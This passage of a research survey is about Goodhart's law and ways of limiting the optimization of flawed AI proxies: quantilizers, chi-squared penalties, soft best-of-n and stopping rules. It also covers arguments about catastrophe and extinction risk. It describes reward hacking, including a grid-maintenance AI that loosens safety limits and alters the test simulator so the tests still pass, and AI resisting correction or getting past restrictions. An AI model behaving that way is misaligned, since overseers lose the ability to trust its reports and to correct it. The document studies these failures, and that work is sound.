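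The kept actions had a total probability of q, and rescaling that total to 1 makes each of them 1/q times as likely as before. If harm can't be negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it was. With the top 1%, that factor is 100. Taylor also proved that no other rule gets a higher expected U under the same limit on how much more likely any action becomes.

In the earlier example, where one option in a million has an error of +100, a top-1% quantilizer picks a faulty option only about one time in 10,000. The average V of its choice is about 2.7, regardless of how many options there are. Always taking the highest U gave an average V of 1.0 with three million options but 3.8 with 10,000, so the quantilizer gives up about 1.1 in average V when the proxy is working.

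Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, because it can make no answer more than n times as likely as it is in a single sample. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit on harm as a top-1% quantilizer. If U is normally distributed, the quantilizer's choice averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, which is higher than best-of-100's average of 2.51, as Taylor's optimality result would suggest.

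Quantilizing doesn't require knowing where the errors are, but catastrophic actions must be rare enough in the trusted distribution that the risk is still acceptable after it is multiplied. A top-1% quantilizer can make an action up to 100 times as likely, so if one trusted action in 10,000 is catastrophic, it could cause a catastrophe one time in 100. The guarantee also weakens over a series of choices. If a disaster requires ten particular steps in a row, and each step becomes up to 100 times as likely, the whole sequence could become 100¹⁰ times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games.

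Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the guarantee in terms of U's errors. If U never underestimates V, and overestimates it by k on average across the trusted actions, then

average V ≥ average U − k/q,

where both averages are over the quantilizer's choices. The guarantee disappears if U can underestimate V by any amount. Suppose half the trusted actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000. The average error is zero, so the trusted distribution looks safe. But if the top 1% by U all come from the harmful half, the quantilizer loses 1,000 every time. Only copying the trusted distribution exactly has a guarantee in this case. If hidden harms instead have a known maximum, either copying the distribution or maximizing U gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.

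A related post, *when to use quantilization*, argues that hidden benefits and harms could both be enormous for an AI with a fully general task, so quantilizing would offer no guarantee. It leaves open whether some narrower, useful tasks meet Taylor's assumptions. It also argues that adding a bonus to U for resembling human behavior is less safe than it sounds, because an agent that maximizes the combined score still tends to settle on a single action, which could contain all of the hidden harm.

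Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, using records of human play as the trusted distribution. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but U measured how far it leaned forward, and an agent trained to maximize U fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximizing agents in all three tasks. They did much better than plain imitation only in the hopping robot task, and only when they learned from the top 1% of human attempts. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including video pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The quantilizers learned from a limited number of recorded games, so they only approximated the method in the theorem.

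### Stopping early

In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, but developers who can't measure V don't know when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a rule for when to stop that needs only U and a limit on how different U and V can be.

An agent's behavior can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps given less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. An agent's total U is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so U rises fastest in the same direction everywhere in the space. V also has a fixed direction, which can differ from U's. The possible behaviors fill a shape with flat sides.

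Suppose that in a two-dimensional room, U rises fastest in the direction 30° north of east and V in the direction 10° south of east, each by 1 per meter. An agent starts in the middle and walks in U's direction. The two directions are 40° apart, so each meter raises V by cos 40°, or about 0.77. When the agent reaches the east wall, it can still raise U by 0.5 per meter by sliding north along the wall, but this lowers V by 0.17 per meter. V therefore rises until the agent reaches the wall and then falls, although the functions U and V stay the same.

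In a room with more walls, each new wall the agent hits turns it further from the direction in which U rises fastest. As optimization continues, U rises more slowly and V becomes more likely to fall.

The stopping rule is based on this slowdown. If the directions in which U and V increase fastest differ by at most θ, the agent should stop when U's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its gain in open space. Until then, V cannot be decreasing. In the example, θ is 40°, so sin θ is 0.64. U's gain along the wall is only 0.5, so the agent stops at the wall, where V is highest.

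Someone who wrongly believed that θ was at most 20° would set the threshold at 0.34 and let the agent continue as V fell. In the worst case, underestimating θ gives no protection. Overestimating it is safe but can stop the agent too early. If V had pointed 10° north of east instead, following the wall would have raised V, but an agent using a θ of 40° would still have stopped.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids, with many pairs of U and V. In 19.3% of cases, V rose and then fell as optimization increased. The rule prevented all of these falls, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world, because it had to guard against every V within the angle. The loss was smaller when U and V were close.

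In practice, developers would have to estimate θ from the reward model's training data or from expert judgments of V. They would also have to estimate the frequencies, which is resource-intensive and imprecise in large environments.

### Chi-squared limits

Another approach keeps the KL penalty's basic idea but measures distance differently. The KL penalty averages the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, while *chi-squared divergence* (χ²) averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, so it penalizes large increases much more heavily.

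In the earlier example, the model that defeats a KL penalty when errors are heavy-tailed raises the probability of an extreme output from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 10,000. Its KL divergence is only about 0.003, but its χ² divergence is about ten billion.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a limit on how badly optimization can go in terms of χ². They begin with a base policy, meaning some existing way of behaving, and assume that U and V have a positive correlation r across what the base policy does. They also assume that the optimized agent never does anything the base policy would never do. Then

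rise in V ≥ (1/r) × [rise in U − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

with both rises measured in standard deviations under the base policy.

The proof splits U into a part that follows V and a remainder Z that has no correlation with V:

U = rV + √(1 − r²) × Z.

All three quantities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. In the worst case, optimization raises U mostly by raising Z. But an agent with a given χ² can't raise the average of Z by more than √χ². Subtracting the largest possible contribution from Z leaves the part of U's rise that must have come from V.

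The result applies to best-of-n sampling. The next table covers the case where U is normally distributed and has a correlation of 0.9 with V.

| Samples, n | Rise in U | Guaranteed change in V | Change in V if U and V are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | +0.35 | +0.51 |
| 10 | 1.54 | +0.71 | +1.38 |
| 50 | 2.25 | +0.11 | +2.02 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −0.61 | +2.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −7.22 | +2.92 |

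The guarantee is best at around ten samples and disappears before 60, whereas in Garrabrant's normal case V would keep rising. A developer who knows only the correlation can't tell which case applies, so they would have to give up much of the possible gain to be sure of avoiding harm.

Developers need some measurements of V to estimate r. If they believe r is 0.9 but it is really 0.5, V could fall by 0.5 standard deviations even at ten samples.

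During training, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a multiple of √χ² from the reward, calculated on the frequencies that Karwowski and colleagues use instead of on the agent's choice at each step. In the diabetes simulation, giving slightly less insulin at every step changes each choice only a little, but over time it can move the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The two measures are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they can differ greatly for an agent that takes many steps.

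They tested five tasks, three of which came from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's earlier study. The table gives the median V over five training runs.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on choices | χ² penalty on frequencies | Trained directly on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
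| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

V fell below the base policy's level in all five tasks without a penalty, and rose above it in all five with the χ² penalty on frequencies. Applying the penalty to frequencies seems to have mattered more than using χ², because a KL penalty on frequencies also did well on blood sugar (−48.9) and traffic (−1.25). For the chatbot, the difference between KL and χ² was within the variation between runs.

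These results are somewhat biased toward the penalties, because the researchers tried several strengths of each and reported the one that gave the highest V. A developer who can't measure V would have to estimate the right strength from r.

### Choosing n and hedging

A developer can limit best-of-n sampling simply by choosing a smaller n. Suppose an answer's true value, V, equals its percentile on the proxy, U, from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% of answers are worthless. The average V is 0.45 for a single answer, peaks at 0.62 with four samples and falls to 0.07 with 50. A developer who thought that only the top 1% were worthless would take about ten samples and get an average V of 0.52. Picking at random from the top 30%, as a quantilizer would, gives 0.69, which is higher than best-of-n sampling gives for any n.

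Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, automate this kind of choice. They take a sample of answers scored on both U and V, convert the U scores to percentiles, and calculate the n at which V stops rising. They also tune "soft" best-of-n, which generates n answers and picks one at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. One setting controls how strongly it favors high scores, from a completely random pick to ordinary best-of-n.

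One test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt, with U equal to V except among the highest scores, where a higher U meant a lower V. With the top 5% reversed, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more V than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples. Other tests used reward models trained on noisy comparisons. Soft best-of-n could stay at the peak in cases where V rose and then fell under ordinary best-of-n, but if the reward model was misleading from the start, the best setting was to ignore it.

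Their method needs measurements of V only once, for calibration, and they suggest that a stronger but more expensive model could supply them. But if that model shares the proxy's mistakes, the calibration will miss them and allow too much optimization.

Khalaf and colleagues also claim to prove that V can change direction at most once as n grows. This is correct if V changes direction at most once as U's percentile rises, but not in general. In the example with one faulty option in a million, V rises, falls and then rises again, and it would still do so if V had upper and lower limits, as the theorem requires. In such cases, an algorithm that looks for the point where V stops changing could find the bottom of a dip instead of a peak.

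Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why no choice of n is ideal. They let ε be the typical size of the reward model's error on the reference model's ordinary answers, where the reference model is the one that generates the samples. They let C measure how rarely that model produces the good answers one hopes to find. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall in V compared with those good answers is at most about

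C/n + ε√n.

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that they include a good answer, which shrinks the first term, but also that they include a badly overrated one, which increases the second. Even with the best n, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks only as ε^(2/3), so making the reward model a thousand times more accurate would reduce it only a hundredfold.

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm that keeps the same limit on optimization however many samples it draws. It discards answers that score below a threshold, then picks among the rest with probabilities proportional to how far they exceed it. If the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the caution setting β is 0.02, the threshold is 0.8, and no answer becomes more than ten times as likely as before. The upper bound on the shortfall now shrinks in proportion to ε, which is the best any algorithm can do in their framework. On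 school mathematics questions, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the new algorithm's accuracy levelled off.

The best β depends on ε and C, which developers may not know. If β is too small, the reward model's errors affect the choice of answer too much, and if it is too large, the algorithm rejects good answers. The penalty for unfamiliar answers that Yu and colleagues tested in 2026 also allows a large n. Training the penalty requires no measurements of V, but developers have to assume that unfamiliar answers are the ones the reward model gets wrong.

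### Going beyond the reference model

Quantilizers and χ² limits treat an action as risky if the trusted model rarely takes it, so they discourage rare brilliant actions as strongly as rare disastrous ones.

Suppose the reference model finds the solution to a hard problem one time in a million. A top-1% quantilizer will give that solution at most one time in 10,000. To give it every time, the quantilizer would have to keep only the top millionth of actions, and its limit on harm would be a million times the reference model's level. An AI that always gave the solution would have a χ² of about a million, so with a correlation of 0.9, Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem would guarantee an improvement only if U rose by more than 436 standard deviations.

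A better algorithm can't remove this problem. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method that samples from the reference model and scores the answers with the reward model, there are cases where the shortfall is at least ε√C/4. In this example C is a million, so the shortfall could be 250 times the reward model's typical error. This can happen because a reward model can be wrong by 1,000ε about one answer in a million and still have a typical error of only ε. Measuring its accuracy on ordinary answers therefore gives almost no information about its accuracy on the rare answer that matters.

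The pandemic simulation may show this drawback. The χ² penalty achieved only 11% of the improvement that came from training directly on V, compared with about 85% for traffic and blood sugar, possibly because the best pandemic policies were very different from the base policy.

A better reference model relaxes the limit, because solutions that were one in a million for an older model may be common for a newer one. Developers could also use each improved model as the next reference. But two rounds of top-1% quantilizing can make a harmful action 10,000 times as likely as at the start. To keep the original protection, people would have to check after each round that the new reference model is still safe. That requires judging V directly on behavior the old model rarely produced.

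## Whether a flawed goal must end in catastrophe

Whether limiting optimization is worthwhile depends on how bad the unlimited optimum would be. Goodhart's curse predicts that U will overestimate V there. An overestimated outcome can still be very good, as in Garrabrant's normal case, so predicting a catastrophe requires a further argument.

### Worley's argument

Gordon Worley draws the most sweeping conclusion from the curse. He cites Yudkowsky's page in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* and assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a person's, will bring either enormous benefits or an existential catastrophe, with little in between. Rejecting a plan that would have worked would then only cause a delay, whereas trusting a plan that fails could cause the catastrophe. He concludes that researchers should choose the assumptions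 least likely to make them trust a bad plan.

One such assumption is whether an AGI will have a mind. If it has none, researchers can align it only through its algorithms and behavior, and Worley argues that the curse makes both approaches fail. Developers who adjust an algorithm keep the changes that make it look best aligned. An AI that infers people's values from their behavior keeps the model that best fits that behavior. Appearance and fit are both proxies, so he expects these methods to produce AGI that diverges from human values. He recommends planning for conscious AGI instead, because researchers could also influence its understanding of the world.

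In a later forum post, Worley extends this to most alignment proposals, arguing that the curse applies whenever someone optimizes based on an observation. He allows that a few methods might avoid it, such as having AIs debate in front of a human judge.

This broader claim undermines the paper's recommendation. Researchers trying to shape a conscious AI's understanding would also have to check whether they had succeeded, and they would keep whichever methods seemed to work.

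Worley also has to show that diverging from human values leads to catastrophe. The curse implies some divergence, but not how large it is. He assumes that mildly bad outcomes hardly ever happen, so even a small divergence probably ends in disaster. He takes that assumption from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and does not defend it in detail. His conclusion therefore still needs a reason why a small error in the goal would cause a huge loss.

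### What happens to the things U leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) offer such a reason in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has several attributes that people value, and V rises whenever any of them does. U counts only some of these attributes. Raising any attribute uses up limited resources. The AI raises U as far as it can.

They prove that if the AI settles on a final state, every attribute that U omits will be at its lowest possible value. If one of them were higher, the AI could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that U counts. That would increase U, so the AI would not have settled there.

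Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. V is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can total at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in U.

Suppose that revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, so V is 16. As the system shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, V rises to its maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. U is 10 at that point and continues to rise until it peaks at 14.1, when diversity and well-being have fallen to zero. V is then also 14.1, lower than at the start.

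This is a loss but hardly a catastrophe, because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero in this version. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions under which V can fall without limit. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and changing the world too much in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This second condition holds, for example, if each attribute matters less and less as it grows, no attribute affects the value of another or the resources another requires, and raising an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources.

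An example with two attributes, a and b, shows how much the outcome depends on the lower limit. Suppose U counts only a, the sum of a and b can't exceed 0, and V = 2 − e^(−a) − e^(−b). At the start, a is −1 and b is 1, so V is about −1.1.

| Lowest possible value of b | V when the AI maximizes U |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1.1 |
| −3 | −18 |
| −5 | −146 |
| −10 | −22,000 |

The AI maximizes the same flawed U in every row. In the first row it achieves the highest possible V, and in the last it causes a disaster. An incomplete goal is therefore most dangerous when it omits something that can go extremely badly, such as whether people survive.

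The mechanism differs from the one in Yudkowsky's argument. Here the AI takes resources away from whatever U leaves out. U has no random errors, and the AI does not need to find a rare outcome that U overrates.

### Improvements that cost nothing

Critics object that the model rules out improvements that make nothing else worse. A better design can make a product both cheaper and more useful, and a mediator who prevents a war can leave both sides better off. A powerful AI might find many improvements like these.

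The model leaves some room for free improvements, because the world need not start at its limits, and until the AI reached them it could raise some attributes without lowering others. But the theorems describe where the search ends, and by then the AI has used up these improvements. Suppose new inventions let the sum of a and b rise to 10, and b can fall as low as −5. The AI still lowers b to −5, and V is still about −146. It puts the extra 10 into a, which is already so high that raising it further adds almost nothing to V.

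The objection is stronger for attributes that support one another. The model assumes that lowering any attribute frees resources for the others. But a factory owner who cares only about output still has a reason to keep the workers healthy, because sick workers produce less. The theorems do not cover this case. The owner would have this reason only while he needed the workers, though, and an AI capable enough to replace people would not have it.

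Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how people could avoid the loss. If the AI keeps every omitted attribute at its current level, and U matches V for the attributes U counts, any gain in U is an equal gain in V. This is hard to arrange because the AI would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

People could instead keep revising U. They would choose the attributes that currently add most to V per unit of resources, let the AI improve those a little, and then choose again. In the recommendation example, they would start with revenue and engagement quality and stop when all four attributes reached 5, where V is at its maximum of 20. This works only if the AI doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up, and leaves them able to change its goal.

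Worley suspects that some researchers disagree with him because they expect AI to improve slowly, with many chances to notice and correct mistakes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result supports those researchers, at least in a simple model, and identifies some conditions they would be relying on.

### Proxies that err in the other direction

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The reverse Goodhart problem* that optimizing a proxy U does not always reduce the true value V. He separates two claims that people often confuse. The first, that maximizing U can't give more V than maximizing V directly, is true of every proxy. The second, that V eventually starts to fall, depends on the particular U and V.

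To show this, he takes a case where V falls and defines another possible goal, V′ = 2U − V. U, V and V′ might change as follows (the numbers are invented).

| U | V | V′ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 15 | 25 |
| 30 | 5 | 55 |

U is off by the same amount for both goals, but it overestimates V and underestimates V′. Someone who wanted V′ would be delighted with the result. Armstrong also gives a more natural example, in which someone who values everyone's total welfare uses the welfare of the worst-off person as a proxy. He concludes that anyone who expects V to fall must be assuming something specific about human values.

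Smith and Winkler's theorem is a partial answer to him, because it implies that pleasant surprises like V′ can't be typical when U is unbiased. But the theorem still allows V to rise as U rises.

One commenter compares Armstrong's construction to drawing a bullseye around where the bullet landed. People choose their goal first and then look for a proxy, so they have no reason to expect the proxy's errors to be helpful. The comparison also suggests that many errors are minor, since a shot aimed an inch to one side misses by an inch. The commenter thinks disaster comes from forgetting a whole dimension, such as how far the bullet should travel. This is similar to the omitted attributes that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe.

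Another commenter gives the best general answer, which is that strong optimization of U leads far away from familiar conditions. A correlation between U and V under those conditions is no reason by itself to expect one elsewhere, so V should fall back to its average. The argument applies to gross domestic product (GDP) and human flourishing, for example, but not to GDP and "twice GDP minus human flourishing", because GDP is part of both.

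This is a good reason to expect proxies to stop working, but it implies only that V returns to its average. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends on how people would fare in a typical unfamiliar world. Armstrong thinks the explanation could be that human values are fragile, so losing one important thing can ruin an otherwise good outcome, though he adds that this may not always hold.

### Whether an AI would search for the highest score

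Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, agrees that maximizing the wrong goal would be extremely dangerous. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he said very few goals would avoid catastrophe if an agent picked whichever possible future scored highest. But he doubted that this is a good description of how people pursue their goals, and has since questioned whether it describes AI.

Turner's main example is his brother, who cares about Turner but presumably has an imperfect idea of what Turner wants. If strong optimization always turned small errors into ruin, a superintelligent version of the brother would create a future worthless to Turner, which Turner finds very implausible. He also expects that he could become much smarter and still help his brother, because he would refuse any change that he could see would make him stop. Turner has since called his presentation of the argument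 somewhat confused, though he still thinks it points to a real problem.

The best reply to Turner is that his claim is untested. He can imagine how he would act with more intelligence, but no person has ever been able to search through anything like the range of plans a superintelligence could consider. Evolution also selected over a very long time for people who care about their relatives, and AI training may not produce anything so durable. Turner answers that evolution explains where the care came from but not why it keeps working when circumstances change. That is reasonable and suggests that imperfect motives can be more robust than the curse implies, but it doesn't show that current training methods produce such motives.

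Turner's other objection concerns how an AI chooses its plans. Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds. They could build one that searches for the plan a simulated expert would rate highest, but that AI would count fooling the expert as a complete success. Or they could build an AI that wants diamonds and uses its estimates only as a guide. Fooling its own estimates would leave this AI with fewer diamonds. Turner argues that developers need not build the first kind. Turner also argues that a sensible agent would avoid rating an enormous number of plans and taking the winner, because it would know that this selects plans that merely look good.

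The distinction removes the incentive to deceive an evaluator, but not the optimizer's curse, because an AI whose goal is diamonds still has to estimate how many each plan would produce. It could stop its search earlier, a form of mild optimization. But unless it can copy a known solution or learn from reliable feedback, it still has to compare new plans using estimates that may be wrong.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, has similar doubts about treating AI as a maximizer. In one issue of the Alignment Newsletter, he praises Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell for formalizing several important ideas, but adds that he does not much like modeling AI risk as a utility maximizer pursuing the wrong reward. He says this is probably a minority view. Present systems don't settle the matter, since best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring output, while a model trained by reinforcement learning may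 only be repeating learned behavior.

### How much people would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an AI that maximizes a fixed goal and ask how much information about V that goal would have to contain to be safe. Their result applies to goals that score only outcomes, not to training an AI to imitate people's actions.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two cases. A robot with a random, untrained controller will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random goal might rearrange the whole world to suit that goal. The researchers assume that the second result is much worse, and call an outcome catastrophic if its average V is below a chosen threshold between the two.

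Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. U rewards it for preventing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but the researchers argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

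They prove that a safe goal must contain at least this much information about V:

(1/p) × D.

Here p is the chance that a capable AI could bring about the most reachable outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability equal to the safety threshold and one that lands heads with probability equal to a baseline, b. The baseline is low when random goals rarely lead to good results.

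The factor 1/p appears because the designers don't know which outcomes the AI will be able to reach. If the outcome that U ranks first is impossible, the AI tries the next one, and so on. When only one outcome in a million is reachable, the AI typically has to go about a million places down the list. U's ranking therefore needs to contain only good outcomes from the top down to a very long way below it.

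Marklund and colleagues argue that this would take an impossible amount of information. For a coding AI, one outcome is a whole history of requests, data and logs. Describing it might take terabytes, and U might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

D depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one in full. If the safety threshold is 0.5 and b is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. Even if p is one in a billion, the theorem's minimum is then about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, and developers already train language models on far more data than that. The true requirement could be much higher, but the minimum is prohibitive only if good outcomes are extraordinarily rare or particular outcomes are even harder to reach.

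The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, so the AI cannot generalize. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by dividing outcomes into groups. The AI can generalize perfectly within a group but not at all between groups, and p becomes the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would still be tiny, but they assume that an AI can reach either every outcome in a group or none.

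That assumption is doubtful for broad groups. A capable AI could almost always find some way to keep the electricity on, even if it couldn't produce a particular history of the grid. If p were close to 1, the minimum would fall to about 4 bits. But outcomes in such a broad group would not all be equally good, because something else could go terribly wrong while the electricity stayed on. The disagreement is therefore about whether any large, easily reached group contains only outcomes that are good in every important way. There may be no such group if human values are as fragile as Armstrong suggests.

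Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimization can help, no matter how little information designers can provide. If some equally promising kinds of uninformed behavior turn out better than others, then some goal, optimized by some limited amount, does better than the best uninformed behavior. The proof does not give designers a way to find the right amount.

### When the size of the error is unknown

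*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers should expect strong optimization to do harm unless they can show otherwise. Developers can't write down everything they want, and training never produces a model that perfectly satisfies even the goal they do write down. The resulting error could grow in any of the many directions that U doesn't control. Nobody can measure how heavy the error's tail is, because nobody can write V as a formula. The paper therefore calls the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization lowers V, a "plausible default".

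They then argue that the failure would lead to a loss of human control. An AI with almost any goal can pursue it better if it stays switched on and gains resources and abilities. As the AI becomes more capable, strong optimization would favor resisting human correction. This argument is separate from the curse, and it gives a reason to think a bad outcome could be hard to reverse.

But uncertainty about the tail does not make the worst case likely. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested had light tails, and even a heavy tail can't lower the average V below its starting point if the error is independent of V. The argument holds only if the largest errors are concentrated among bad outcomes.

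Imperfect training can also make a model safer. Misleading data may give a model the wrong goal, but if it falls short only because developers stopped training early, it has had less opportunity to exploit U's errors. Maier and colleagues mention early stopping as one reason models don't fully satisfy their training goals, and later suggest it as a way to limit optimization. They want developers to leave a safety margin, but they also argue that nobody can know in advance where V will start to fall, so developers couldn't be sure the margin was wide enough.

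### What it would take to test the claim

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine a more extreme hypothesis, that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it far enough. They take no position on whether it is true. The hypothesis doesn't specify how much optimization this would require, so someone could accept it and still believe no real AI will reach that point.

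They ask what a theoretical model would have to include to test the usual argument for the hypothesis. According to that argument, people will describe their values imperfectly, and an AI with the wrong goal will have reasons to take the environment apart for resources. People depend on that environment, so enough disruption would kill them. Restrictions on the AI would eventually fail, because it could persuade people to help it, copy itself, tamper with the restrictions or do something nobody had foreseen.

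Each step of the argument adds a requirement for the model. The model can't simply give the AI an action called "harm", because the difficulty of defining harm is part of the problem. The AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything, and some outcomes must represent human extinction. The model must also include at least one way around restrictions. A boat-racing game doesn't meet these requirements even if the boat can crash and kill its captain, since nothing in the game represents the fate of humanity.

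By these standards, neither Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model nor Marklund and colleagues' is enough to test the extinction hypothesis. The first treats the things people value as basic variables, and the second assigns values to outcomes at random. Neither represents how an AI might escape restrictions. Both can still test parts of the argument, and Kovarik and colleagues suggest that studying the parts separately could be informative.

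A model that met every condition might be too complicated to solve. Researchers could run experiments instead, but the most informative ones might require building an AI powerful enough to be dangerous. Kovarik and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that current scientific methods can't establish whether the risk is real.

They also doubt that repeatedly correcting an AI's goal would fully solve the problem. If people keep rewarding the AI for behavior they approve of, it may learn to maximize their approval over the long term. Approval is itself a proxy for what people want, so each correction could become part of what the AI optimizes.
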